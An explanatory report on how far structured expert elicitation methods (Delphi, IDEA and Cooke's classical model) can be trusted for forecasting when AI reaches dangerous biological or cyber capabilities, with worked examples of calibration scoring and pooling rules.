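# How far to trust structured expert elicitation on when AI will reach dangerous capabilities

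## What is being forecast and what makes a forecast trustworthy

Structured expert elicitation is a family of fixed procedures for collecting specialists' probability judgments, checking them and combining them into one estimate. Analysts use it when they need a number and have too few data to calculate one. The nuclear power industry has long used it to estimate the probability of rare accidents. Researchers now apply it to questions about AI, including when AI systems will be able to give serious help to people planning biological or cyber attacks.

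The best-known procedures are Delphi, Cooke's method and IDEA. Baret, Révai and colleagues reviewed all three for an OECD project on AI and human skills. In a Delphi study, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and may then revise their own. Cooke's method, also called the classical method, tests each expert on questions with known answers and gives more weight to those who score well. In IDEA, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", experts estimate alone, discuss their differences and estimate alone again before an analyst combines the results.

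### Why developers and governments want dates

The large AI companies base their safety policies on capability thresholds, which are stated levels of AI ability at which the company thinks risk rises enough to call for a response. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is an AI system that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. At this threshold, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, commits to filters on dangerous requests and to security controls, among other measures. A higher threshold covers novel weapons and requires stronger protection.

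Some of that protection takes a long time to build. In October 2026 Anthropic (2026) reported on a security project whose first goal was set in May. The company had a prototype and had studied which systems would take longest to change before the company could work cut off from outside networks. A developer that starts such work when a test shows its model has passed the threshold has started too late. The research organisation METR accounts for this in its template for company policies, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which requires some security measures to be in place before the developer trains a model that reaches the tier in question.

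European regulators also want dates. Developers who sign the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, agree to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys and pooled forecasts, but must state their assumptions. The chairs who drafted the chapter also urged the EU's AI Office to create a foresight unit, because nobody there had the job of watching the frontier of AI development.

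Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a test establishes only the minimum a model can do, which is a reason to ask experts as well as test the models. Their example is GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model that at first exploited 5% of the software flaws of one type in a security benchmark. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. Barnett and Thiergart add that developers cannot count on a milder ability appearing first as a warning. Newer models do not make their argument obsolete, because it concerns what tests can prove.

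Past cases are the other obvious source of evidence, but there are few. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points to decades of breach reports and vulnerability databases in cyber security, but finds nothing comparable for biological attacks, where experts must reason about events that have not happened. Even in cyber security, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) found little data tying realised harm directly to AI when they set out to model it in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. Analysts ask experts because the alternatives are worse, which does not establish how good the experts are.

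### Four events, four dates

The question "When will AI reach dangerous capabilities?" is too vague to answer or check. A panel could be forecasting the date of any of four events.

The easiest outcome to check is a benchmark score, a result on a standard set of test problems, because anyone with the model and the problems can find out whether the model has reached it. METR's template includes a clear example for cyber attack, a model that succeeds half the time on problems that would take a median human expert eight hours.

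Forecasts can also be about measured uplift to novices, which is the increase in their success at a task from having access to an AI system. Researchers measure it by giving one group the AI and withholding it from another. The result depends on what the second group has instead. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the tools available in 2021 as the baseline for novices, while Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Whether a threshold has been reached also depends on how much uplift counts. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one developer for setting its thresholds at "material uplift" without specifying an amount. Two experts who agree about everything AI will do can still give dates years apart for reaching such a threshold.

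Real use by attackers is a third event, and in cyber it has already happened. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, an espionage operator apparently linked to the Russian state used AI agents that rebuilt its malicious software whenever security products detected it. Developers find such cases only where they look, so first use may have come earlier than the recorded date of discovery.

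Last is harm. The 272 participants in a Delphi study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), judged harm directly: for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk they put the chance of a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths, at 10% or higher if things carried on as usual. A panel on harm has to judge much besides AI. Murray and colleagues break the risk into factors that an analyst multiplies together:

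expected harm per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

Suppose the world sees one serious attempt a year, and each has a 1% chance of success (both numbers are invented). The average wait for a success is then 100 years. If AI doubles the chance of success, the average wait falls to 50 years. That would be a very large uplift, but the harm could still come decades later.

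Biology shows how far apart the events can be. By 2025 leading models were outscoring experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, including in virology. Yet *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) found that in a laboratory trial in summer 2025, 5.2% of novices with AI finished the core work, against 6.6% of those with only the internet. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) covers eight sets of computer-based tasks, on which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases of research that could have aided weapons development, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*.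 These were attempts at research, not attacks, so a panel could have dated the threshold to 2025 or earlier if it went by benchmarks but would still be waiting if it went by harm.

Thresholds that sound alike can also have forecast dates that are years apart. The median dates in one forecast, *AI and biological risk*, run from late 2025 for AI that helps novices acquire and use biological weapons to early 2028 for AI that helps them develop new ones. The gaps can be much larger when the definitions are broader. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Full automation requires adoption as well as ability, but adoption seems unlikely to account for all 69 years between the two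 dates.

OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. This caution is sensible, but it means that a company may announce that a threshold has been crossed before any model has the capability. Anyone scoring such forecasts also needs to distinguish questions about the date of the announcement from questions about the date of the capability, because the answers may differ.

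### Calibration, informativeness and weights

An expert can express uncertainty about a quantity with quantiles, which are values that the expert thinks the truth will fall below with a stated probability. If an expert's 5% quantile for a benchmark score is 40 and the 95% quantile is 80, the expert is 90% sure that the score will be between 40 and 80.

A single 90% interval proves little, because a good forecaster should miss one time in ten. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur (Cooke and his followers also call it statistical accuracy). Suppose an expert gives 90% intervals for ten questions and only five contain the truth. A well-calibrated expert would expect nine hits and would get five or fewer in about one in 600 sets of ten, so this expert is overconfident. Seven hits would be much weaker evidence, since a well-calibrated expert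 gets seven or fewer about 7% of the time. These figures assume that the questions are independent. Questions about AI progress may not be, because one surprising model can put several answers outside their intervals at once.

Calibration alone is not enough, because an expert can appear calibrated by giving ranges too wide to be useful, such as "between 0 and 100" for every question. The second quality to look for is informativeness, which measures how narrow an expert's distributions are compared with a flat background distribution that treats every value in a broad range as equally likely. Narrower intervals are more likely to miss the truth, so the best expert gives narrow intervals that still contain it about as often as promised.

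To check either, the analyst has to compare experts' forecasts with known answers. The target question, which the analyst ultimately wants answered, has no known answer yet. An example is the year in which a trial will show a given uplift. The analyst therefore uses seed questions, which are test questions whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know, but the experts do not. Scores on seed questions can set performance weights, which give some experts more influence than others on the target question. The alternative is equal weights. Suppose one expert puts the chance of reaching a threshold by the end of 2028 at 20% and another puts it at 60%. Equal weights give 40%. If the first expert did better on the seed questions and gets three quarters of the weight, the combined forecast is 30%.

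Group discussion can add anchoring and herding. Anchoring happens when a number people have already seen pulls their later estimates towards it. If the question mentions 2030, for example, answers may drift towards 2030. Herding happens when people move their estimates towards those of others without new evidence, so agreement grows faster than accuracy. If ten experts begin with dates spread over twelve years, see each other's answers and end within four, the group looks more certain, but that certainty is justified only if somebody brought a new fact or a better argument. Baret and colleagues list overconfidence and groupthink among the results of badly managed discussion.

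### What is special about dates

An event that has not yet happened cannot happen before today, but there is no limit on how late it can happen, so the distribution of possible dates has a long tail of later years. This makes the mean a poor summary. If five experts answer 2028, 2029, 2029, 2030 and 2060, their median is 2029, but their mean is 2035, a year that none of them expects.

The event may also never happen. Progress might stall, or safeguards might work, and preventing the event is the purpose of forecasting use and harm. Suppose that in January 2027 an expert gives a threshold a 30% chance of being reached by the end of 2027, a 50% chance by the end of 2029, and a 15% chance of never being reached. The probabilities attached to dates then add up to 85%, so there is no 95% quantile, and an analyst who insists on one forces the expert to invent a date. Dropping the "never" and rescaling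 the rest also distorts the forecast, because it moves the median from the end of 2029 to about March of that year.

The probabilities in the same forecast change as time passes without the event. If 2027 ends without it, the outcomes to which the expert gave 30% are ruled out. Of the remaining 70 percentage points, 20 are for 2028 and 2029, so the chance of the event by the end of 2029 is now 20/70, or 29%, and the chance that it never happens has risen from 15% to 21%. An expert who still says 50% by the end of 2029 needs a new reason for it.

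With AI, even current capabilities are uncertain. The GPT-4 Turbo case shows that a model may have an ability for months before anyone draws it out, so a careful panel assigns some probability to the possibility that AI has already reached the dangerous capability and nobody has checked.

A forecast can also be out of date before it is published. OpenAI warned in June 2025 that coming models might reach its "high" level of biological risk, and in July it released one that it rated at that level, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Axios also reports that OpenAI's August 2025 model scored 27% on a hacking exercise and its November model scored 76%. If a panel had collected its first answers in August and reported in November, those answers would have been out of date. Sarma and colleagues concede that if the shortest forecasts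 for general AI are right, events may overtake much of the preparation they recommend.

### What the evidence has to show

A procedure deserves trust on these questions only if its forecasts are accurate out of sample, meaning on questions that nobody used to choose or weight the experts. If experts are chosen because they did best on twenty questions, their record on those twenty doesn't show that they will do well on others. The procedure's uncertainty intervals must also contain the true value as often as stated, and be narrow enough to guide a decision.

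The procedure must also forecast better than simpler methods, such as an equally weighted average of the same experts' first answers, given without discussion, or a trend line through past results, which needs no experts. A panel that takes four months and does no better than a trend line has wasted its members' time, however well its organisers ran it.

Hardly anyone can yet run these tests directly for dangerous AI capabilities, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from controlled experiments and from fields where outcomes are already known, and it applies better to some of the four events than to others. Benchmark scores come out every few months, so a panel's forecasts of them can soon be checked against both the outcome and the trend line. For biological harm, there is no past data from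 which to extrapolate a trend, so trust in a panel's date has to rest on how well similar panels did on other questions.

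## How Delphi and IDEA panels reach a group estimate

Delphi and IDEA differ in what happens between the experts' first answers and their last, and in what the experts have to write down.

### Delphi's rounds

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer introduced Delphi in the early 1950s at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that worked for the US Air Force. They asked seven experts how many Hiroshima-type atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and later rounds narrowed the range to between 167 and 360. The highest answer went from 100 times the lowest to about twice the lowest. Nobody has been able to check the result, so the exercise is evidence that Delphi brings experts' answers closer together, but not that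 it makes them more accurate.

Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, gave Delphi's aim as the "most reliable opinion consensus" of a group. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, defined the procedure by three features. The experts answer anonymously, which limits the influence of dominant members. The organisers control the feedback, so the experts see a summary of the answers without the irrelevant talk that fills many meetings. The group's answer is a statistic, usually the median, so the experts don't have to agree.

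In a Delphi panel on when AI will reach some capability threshold, each expert first writes down a year. The organisers then send everyone the median and the quartiles, which mark off the middle half of the answers, and ask for a second estimate. Helmer-Hirschberg's *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (1967) describes a version with four questionnaires, in which the organisers invite anyone outside the middle half to defend the answer or reconsider it. RAND still recommends Delphi for questions of this kind. Its *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023) lists forecasting when an event will occur among the method's common uses.

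The organisers also need a stopping rule, which can be a fixed number of rounds or a criterion that the answers must meet. *An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors* advises them to choose the rule before collecting any data. Otherwise they can stop at whichever round gives the result they like.

The median is mathematically guaranteed to be at least as close to the true date as half the panel's answers are. If the true date is later than the median, for example, everyone who named the median or an earlier year is at least as far off. But the guarantee is weak, as Dalkey admits. If every expert is ten years too early, the median will also be ten years too early.

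### What "consensus" means

Dalkey expected that experts might still disagree widely at the end of an exercise, but many later users have made agreement the goal. Of the 287 consensus-seeking studies reviewed in *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* (Schifano and Niederberger, 2025), 81% defined consensus as a percentage of the panel agreeing. *Prioritization of public health financing, organization, and workforce transformation* cites cut-offs of 70%, 75% and 80%, and *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences* reports a range from 20% to 100%. *Use of Delphi in health sciences research* reports that about 26% of Delphi studies do not define consensus.

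Whether a panel reaches consensus can also depend on the rating scale. Schifano and Niederberger describe a comparison of scales with three, five and nine points, all with a 75% cut-off for consensus. The nine-point scale produced the most consensus and the five-point scale the least, partly because the number of points that counted as agreement differed between scales.

Some researchers also require stability, meaning that answers hardly change between rounds. Even strong, stable agreement is little evidence of accuracy. Suppose five experts name 2027, 2028, 2030, 2033 and 2040, see that the median is 2030, and all give 2030 in the second round. The spread has shrunk from thirteen years to zero, and a third round would give the same answers, so the panel passes any test of agreement or stability. But the median is still 2030, so if the true date is 2036, the group estimate is six years too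 early, just as it was before the feedback.

The median improves only if some experts move their estimates from one side of it to the other. In Dalkey's experiments, students' second estimates seemed to move toward both the group median and the true answer, but much more strongly toward the median. Schifano and Niederberger note that some panellists may also side with the majority simply to end the study.

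*Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974), published by RAND, concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. It is hard to say how far this conclusion applies today, because "Delphi" now covers so many procedures. In Schifano and Niederberger's review, 43% of the studies reported using a "modified" Delphi.

When a Delphi panel collects only single dates, their spread measures disagreement among the experts but not each expert's own uncertainty. If ten experts all answer 2030, the spread is zero, even if each thinks they could easily be five years out. In two experiments, Dalkey asked for quartiles as well as a middle estimate and added the individual distributions together. The combined distributions were, on average, three times as wide as the spread of the single answers.

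### IDEA's two private estimates

Experts on an IDEA panel state that uncertainty from the start. IDEA grew out of requests from the Australian government for help with biosecurity decisions, and its developers refined it in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency began in 2011. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, gives the fullest instructions.

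The organisers recruit about 10 to 20 people with varied backgrounds. In the "investigate" step, each expert works alone on the questions and gives a first private estimate with an uncertainty range. Experts may consult any source and anyone outside the panel, but not each other. Hemming and colleagues suggest holding back most background data until this round is over, because experts may anchor on whatever numbers they receive.

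The analyst then puts everyone's estimates on one graph, under code names, and the panel discusses them. A facilitator picks out contrasting answers and asks what could make the true value very high or very low. The discussion often reveals that two experts have read the question differently. On a question about AI, one may have estimated when a model will first have an ability, and the other when someone will first use that ability in an attack. Afterwards everyone gives a second private estimate, and the analyst combines these mathematically.

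The experts never have to agree. They use the discussion to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and test arguments. Hemming and colleagues justify this step by citing tests in which a single discussion stage made a Delphi process more accurate. By contrast, experts using the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) meet and settle on one distribution, as Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020) explain in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*. If they cannot agree, SHELF's developers recommend asking what a rational, impartial observer of the discussion would believe.

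Hemming and colleagues illustrate IDEA with a question about the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. In the first round all but one of the experts gave a best guess of 0.50 or lower, but the outlier's answer raised the group mean to 10.16. After the discussion three experts, including the outlier, changed their estimates, and the mean fell to 0.32. The true figure was 0.14. The discussion clearly helped, but much of the error it corrected came from using the mean, since the median of the first-round answers could not have been above 0.50.

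Hemming and colleagues allow between two weeks and four months to prepare a full exercise, and another two to six weeks to collect the judgments. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) have already used IDEA for questions about AI in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*.

### The four-part question

When the answer is a quantity, IDEA asks each expert for four things, in this order:

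1. the lowest plausible value
2. the highest plausible value
3. a best guess
4. how confident the expert is, from 50% to 100%, that the truth lies between the lowest and highest values

Experts give their limits before their best guess because those who start with a best guess tend to anchor on it and set the limits too close. The word "plausible" discourages limits too wide to be useful. The minimum confidence is 50% because a lower figure would mean that the truth probably lies outside the interval, which is rarely what the expert means.

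*Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs‐Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010) compared this format with the more usual one, in which the analyst sets the confidence level and the expert supplies an interval to match. Letting experts choose their own level seems to reduce overconfidence but does not remove it. Across three studies, 80% intervals contained the truth 68% of the time.

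One expert may be 60% confident and another 90%, so the analyst has to convert their intervals to a common level, usually 80% or 90%, before comparing them. Hemming and colleagues do this by stretching or shrinking each side of the interval in proportion:

new lower end = B − (B − L) × S/C

new upper end = B + (U − B) × S/C

L is the expert's lowest value, U is the highest value, B is the best guess, C is the expert's stated confidence, and S is the confidence level the analyst wants.

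### Why the rescaling fails for dates

Suppose that in December 2026 an expert estimates that AI will reach a threshold in 2027 at the earliest and 2033 at the latest, with a best guess of 2029 and 60% confidence in the interval. Each year here means 1 January of that year. To convert the interval to 80% confidence, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each bound by 80/60, or about 1.33. The lower distance grows from 2 years to 2.7 and the upper from 4 years to 5.3, so the new interval runs from about 2026.3 to 2034.3.

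The lower end is now in spring 2026, more than half a year before the expert answered. Such a date is possible, but the arithmetic produced it and the expert never gave it.

For an ordinary quantity, such as a starfish density, the truth can lie on either side of an expert's interval, so stretching both sides is a reasonable shortcut. Here the expert left 40% of the probability outside the interval, and unless the threshold has already been passed unnoticed, almost all of that 40% must be assigned to dates after the start of 2033 or to "never". Hemming and colleagues cut off intervals that extend beyond reasonable bounds, but cutting this one off at December 2026 still leaves the upper end too early. If the expert thinks the chance of the event is the same in every year from 2027 on, the shortened interval holds only about 67% of the probability, despite being labelled 80%. On the same assumption,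 the expert's probability that the event has happened would not reach 90% until early 2042.

Extending the same formula to 100% makes the problem clearer. The resulting interval ends in 2035.7, which would mean the expert was certain that the threshold would be reached by then, but the expert never said that.

Hemming and colleagues use the rescaled intervals mainly to help a panel compare answers, and they tell experts to correct any interval that does not match their beliefs. But the analyst also averages the rescaled intervals to get the group's result, so any error the experts don't correct ends up in the forecast.

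Asking for cumulative probabilities avoids the problem. The expert gives the chance that AI will have reached the threshold by the end of each of several years. The expert in the example might say 2% by the end of 2026, 30% by the end of 2028, 62% by the end of 2032 and 80% by the end of 2040. The first figure covers the possibility that a model already has the ability, and the 20% left over covers later dates and "never". The figures need no rescaling, and if one is lower than the figure for an earlier year, the analyst can see at once that there is a mistake.

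IDEA can accommodate this without much change. It already uses a three-part question for the probability of a single event, asking for the lowest, highest and best estimates, and reaching a threshold by the end of 2028 is such an event. The form does get longer, because asking about four years takes four questions for each threshold, and Hemming and colleagues recommend no more than 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face work. Experts may also anchor on the years printed on the form.

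### Three ways to pool the same answers

Pooling experts' estimates is usually worth doing. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) checked forecasts of 14 events on the Great Barrier Reef and found that the pooled answers almost always beat the individual ones (*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*). But the choice of pooling rule can change a forecast of dates a great deal, even when every expert has equal weight.

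An analyst can take the median or the mean of the experts' dates at each level of probability. IDEA panels usually use the mean, a method called averaging quantiles. The analyst can also choose a date and average the probabilities that the experts give for the event happening by then, which statisticians call a linear pool.

The table applies all three rules to three invented experts. Each expert's probability is zero at the start of 2027 and rises in straight lines through the dates shown, reaching 100% in 2033 for expert A, 2041 for B and 2080 for C. A date of 2028.0 means 1 January 2028.

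| | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date | Chance before 2029 | Chance after start of 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 2028.0 | 2029.0 | 2031.0 | 50% | 0% |
| Expert B | 2028.0 | 2031.0 | 2036.0 | 23% | 0% |
| Expert C | 2030.0 | 2039.0 | 2060.0 | 7% | 39% |
| Median of dates | 2028.0 | 2031.0 | 2036.0 | 23% | 0% |
| Averaged quantiles | 2028.7 | 2033.0 | 2042.3 | 13% | 7% |
| Averaged probabilities | 2028.1 | 2030.9 | 2049.5 | 27% | 13% |

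The medians are about two years apart, but the tails differ much more. The 90% date is 2036 under one rule and 2049 under another. Averaging probabilities gives a 27% chance that AI reaches the threshold before 2029, while averaging quantiles gives 13%. A developer deciding whether to start slow security work would want to know which rule the analyst used.

The median here is the same as expert B's estimate. Expert C could have put the 90% date at 2200 without changing the result, which is useful if C is mistaken and harmful if C has seen something the others missed.

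Averaging quantiles hides disagreement about where the range should lie, because the width of the pooled range is just the average of the experts' widths. The experts' ranges from the 10% date to the 90% date are 3, 8 and 30 years wide, so the pooled range is 13.7 years wide. In the extreme case where one expert is certain of 2028 and another is certain of 2048, averaging their quantiles puts all the probability on 2038, which both rule out. Averaging their probabilities instead gives 2028 and 2048 a 50% chance each.

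Averaging quantiles also fails when an expert gives "never" a probability above 10%, because that expert then has no 90% date to average. Averaging probabilities still works. If expert C gave "never" 20%, the pooled probability would be one third of that, or about 7%.

Williams and colleagues describe another rule, the logarithmic pool, which raises each expert's probability density to the power of that expert's weight and then multiplies the results. Because of the multiplication, if any expert gives a date zero probability, the pool does too. Expert A allows no chance of a date after 2033, so the pool would allow none either, whatever B and C thought.

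Hemming and colleagues prefer averaging quantiles because it is quick, easy to explain and needs no assumptions about the shape of each expert's distribution. They acknowledge that large cross-validation studies have found that it performs poorly compared with pooling fitted distributions. According to work reviewed in *Aggregating predictions from experts* (McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues, 2019), averaging probabilities produces a combined distribution that is too wide when every expert is well calibrated but their distributions differ. The paper adds that there is no accepted theory of how an analyst should combine experts' judgments.

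For dates of dangerous capabilities, averaging probabilities still seems the better default. It allows for the possibility that a capability never arrives, and it keeps the early dates that some experts take seriously. The wider range it produces is a fault only if the experts' own ranges are already wide enough, and those are more often too narrow.

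## How Cooke's method weights experts by test questions

Cooke's method gives experts a test and weights them by their results, whereas equal weighting gives a panel's worst forecaster as much influence as its best. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, described the method in his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*. He called it the classical model because it scores experts with hypothesis tests, a tool of classical statistics. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) lists 45 panels that had used it, on subjects from nuclear accidents to bank risk.

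The experts agree to the method before anyone knows what result it will produce, and they don't have to agree on an answer. Anyone who later rejects the result has to show what was wrong with the method.

### The calibration score

Each expert answers a set of seed questions and the target questions, giving 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for each. Suppose a seed question asks what the best AI model will score on a benchmark next month, and an expert answers 60, 70 and 80. These numbers divide the possible scores into four bins. The expert has given a 5% chance to scores up to 60, 45% to scores from 60 to 70, 45% to scores from 70 to 80, and 5% to scores above 80.

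Once the answers are known, the analyst counts how many of them fell into each of the expert's bins. Over many questions, a well-calibrated expert's shares should be close to 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. The analyst measures the mismatch with this statistic:

T = 2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/0.05) + s₂ ln(s₂/0.45) + s₃ ln(s₃/0.45) + s₄ ln(s₄/0.05)]

N is the number of seed questions, s₁ to s₄ are the actual shares, and an empty bin adds zero. The part in square brackets is the relative information of the actual shares with respect to the expected ones. It is zero if they match exactly and grows as they diverge.

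The calibration score is a p-value, the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance. The analyst computes it from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, assuming that the seed questions are independent.

Two invented experts each answer ten seed questions. The true values fall in expert A's four bins 1, 4, 4 and 1 times, and in expert B's 4, 3, 1 and 2 times.

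T for A = 20 × (0.1 ln 2 + 0.4 ln 0.889 + 0.4 ln 0.889 + 0.1 ln 2) = 0.89

T for B = 20 × (0.4 ln 8 + 0.3 ln 0.667 + 0.1 ln 0.222 + 0.2 ln 4) = 16.74

The calibration scores are 0.83 for A and 0.0008 for B, so A's is about 1,000 times as high. The table also shows some other ways ten true answers can fall relative to an expert's quantiles.

| Truths in each bin | Truths inside the 90% intervals | T | Calibration score |
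|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 (expert A) | 8 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 10 | 2.11 | 0.55 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 7 | 3.56 | 0.31 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 6 | 6.22 | 0.10 |
| 0, 1, 9, 0 | 10 | 9.47 | 0.02 |
| 4, 3, 1, 2 (expert B) | 4 | 16.74 | 0.0008 |

Expert A has the best score possible with ten questions, because the ideal result, half a true value in each outer bin, can't be matched exactly. The expert with 0, 1, 9 and 0 has intervals that always contain the true value but medians that are nearly always too low. If the questions asked for dates, this expert would be consistently too early, and counting how often the intervals contained the true value would not reveal it.

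### The information score

The second score measures informativeness. For each question, the analyst calculates it over the whole range of possible values:

information = 0.05 ln(0.05/r₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05/r₄)

Here r₁ to r₄ are the shares of the range that the four bins take up. On a range from 0 to 100, the answers 60, 70 and 80 have an information score of 1.16. Answers twice as far apart, 50, 70 and 90, score 0.58. The expert's overall information score is the average over the seed questions. The true answers affect it only where they help to set the range.

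If a quantity has no natural limits, the analyst takes the smallest interval that covers every expert's quantiles and the true value, then usually extends it by 10% at each end. By widening this interval, one expert's extreme answer can make the other experts look more informative.

The score measures how concentrated an expert's probability is, which differs slightly from the width of the interval. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) compares an expert who answers 40, 50 and 60 with one who answers 15, 17 and 75. The second interval is three times as wide, but the two scores are almost the same because the second expert puts 45% of the probability between 15 and 17.

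### From scores to a pooled forecast

An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, provided that the calibration score reaches a cut-off:

weight ∝ calibration score × information score, or zero below the cut-off

Suppose expert B is twice as informative as expert A, with scores of 1.16 and 0.58. If both are above the cut-off, A still gets 99.8% of the weight. B would have to be about 1,000 times as informative as A to get the same weight. But the information scores of 322 experts in Hanea and Nane's data run from 0.25 to 3.81, so the highest is only about 15 times the lowest.

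This imbalance is deliberate. *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (Cooke, 2016) describes the calibration score as "fast" and the information score as "slow", meaning that calibration reacts far more strongly to changes in an expert's answers. Information mainly separates experts who are about equally well calibrated.

The analyst then averages the experts' probabilities using these weights. If A had forecast 20% in the earlier example and B 60%, the weighted forecast would be 20.1%. Cooke calls the pooled distribution the "decision maker".

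The pool also produces answers to the seed questions, so the analyst can score it like another expert, and usually uses that score to set the cut-off. The analyst ranks the experts by calibration, forms a pool from the best one alone, then the best two, and so on until everyone is in, and keeps the pool with the highest combined score. Cooke's theory required a cut-off but didn't determine its value. The statistician Simon French suggested this way of choosing it, according to Cooke (2008) in *Response to discussants*.

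A variant called item weights uses each expert's information score on the individual question instead of the average. An expert who knows little about one question can then give a wide interval and lose influence on that question only. This works only if experts can tell which questions they know little about, and Cooke and Goossens report anecdotal evidence that training helps.

The method is awkward to use for dates because it needs a 95% quantile, and an expert who thinks AI may never reach the capability may not have one. Asking instead for the probability that AI reaches it by a given year changes the type of question. Hanea and Nane note that a version of the model for event probabilities exists, but analysts have rarely used it and it needs many more seed questions. An analyst could set weights using questions about benchmark scores and apply them to probabilities about dates, but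 this assumes that the same experts are good at both. Hanea and Nane advise using the same format for seed and target questions. They cite two studies in which experts who did well at giving quantiles tended to do worse at judging how quantities depend on one another.

### What the method can detect

Cooke's method penalizes overconfidence heavily. An expert who narrows every interval raises their information score a little but risks losing most of their calibration score. Overconfidence is also common. Of the 322 experts, 73% had calibration scores below 0.05, while only about 5% of well-calibrated experts should score that low. Equal weighting would often give most of the influence to experts who had failed the test.

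Pooling alone offsets some of the experts' poor scores, however. Hanea and Nane also scored 222 pooled distributions, a third of them equally weighted, and only 6.7% fell below 0.05. The analysts had set the performance weights using the same seed questions, which inflates the scores of the performance-weighted pools but not those of the equally weighted ones.

Testing the pool can also show that a whole panel has failed. Four experts on how radioactive material moves through soil answered 31 seed questions. All four scored very badly, as did both the weighted and the equally weighted pool, with calibration scores of about 0.0001. Cooke and Goossens rechecked the questions and the data, found no explanation, and attributed the result to a small panel and bad luck. The organisers would not have had this warning from a Delphi panel without test questions.

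### Evidence against an expert is not the size of the error

The calibration score is a p-value, so it depends on the number of questions as well as on how wrong the expert is. Suppose the true answers to ten questions fall 2, 3, 3 and 2 across expert D's four ranges, so that four lie outside D's 90% intervals. D's calibration score is 0.10. If D answers twenty questions and the counts double to 4, 6, 6 and 4, the score drops to 0.006, because the analyst has more evidence of the same overconfidence.

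This changes the weights even when everyone answers the same questions. If A and D have equal information scores, A gets about 8 times D's weight with ten questions, and more than 100 times with twenty if each expert's proportions stay the same.

Cooke replies that he borrows the language of hypothesis testing without rejecting any expert, and that the score measures how far the data support the expert's probabilities. That describes the score fairly, but it doesn't explain why an expert's influence should be proportional to it. The weights depend on the numerical values of the scores and not only on their ranking, as Calleo (2026) points out in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*.

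Hanea and Nane, who favour the method, give an example of how odd the result can be. Two experts give identical answers to ten questions, except that on four of them one expert's median is exactly right. The rules count a truth that equals the median as falling in the lower of the two middle bins, so the ten truths are spread 1, 6, 2 and 1 across this expert's four bins. Because of those four exact medians, this expert's calibration score is 0.39, less than half the other expert's 0.83. Hanea and Nane conclude that analysts should not read much into the difference between two scores that are both above about 0.05, but the weighting formula lets such differences strongly affect the experts' weights.

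The calibration score also doesn't measure the size of a miss. If a threshold is reached after an expert's 95% date, the expert gets the same mark whether the miss is one month or twenty years. Cooke defends this in the interview *Building on Foundations* (2021) because seed questions often come in different units. Nobody can sensibly add an error in bacterial counts to an error in micrograms of nitrogen per litre. The defence is weaker for a panel whose questions all ask for dates, since every error is then in years.

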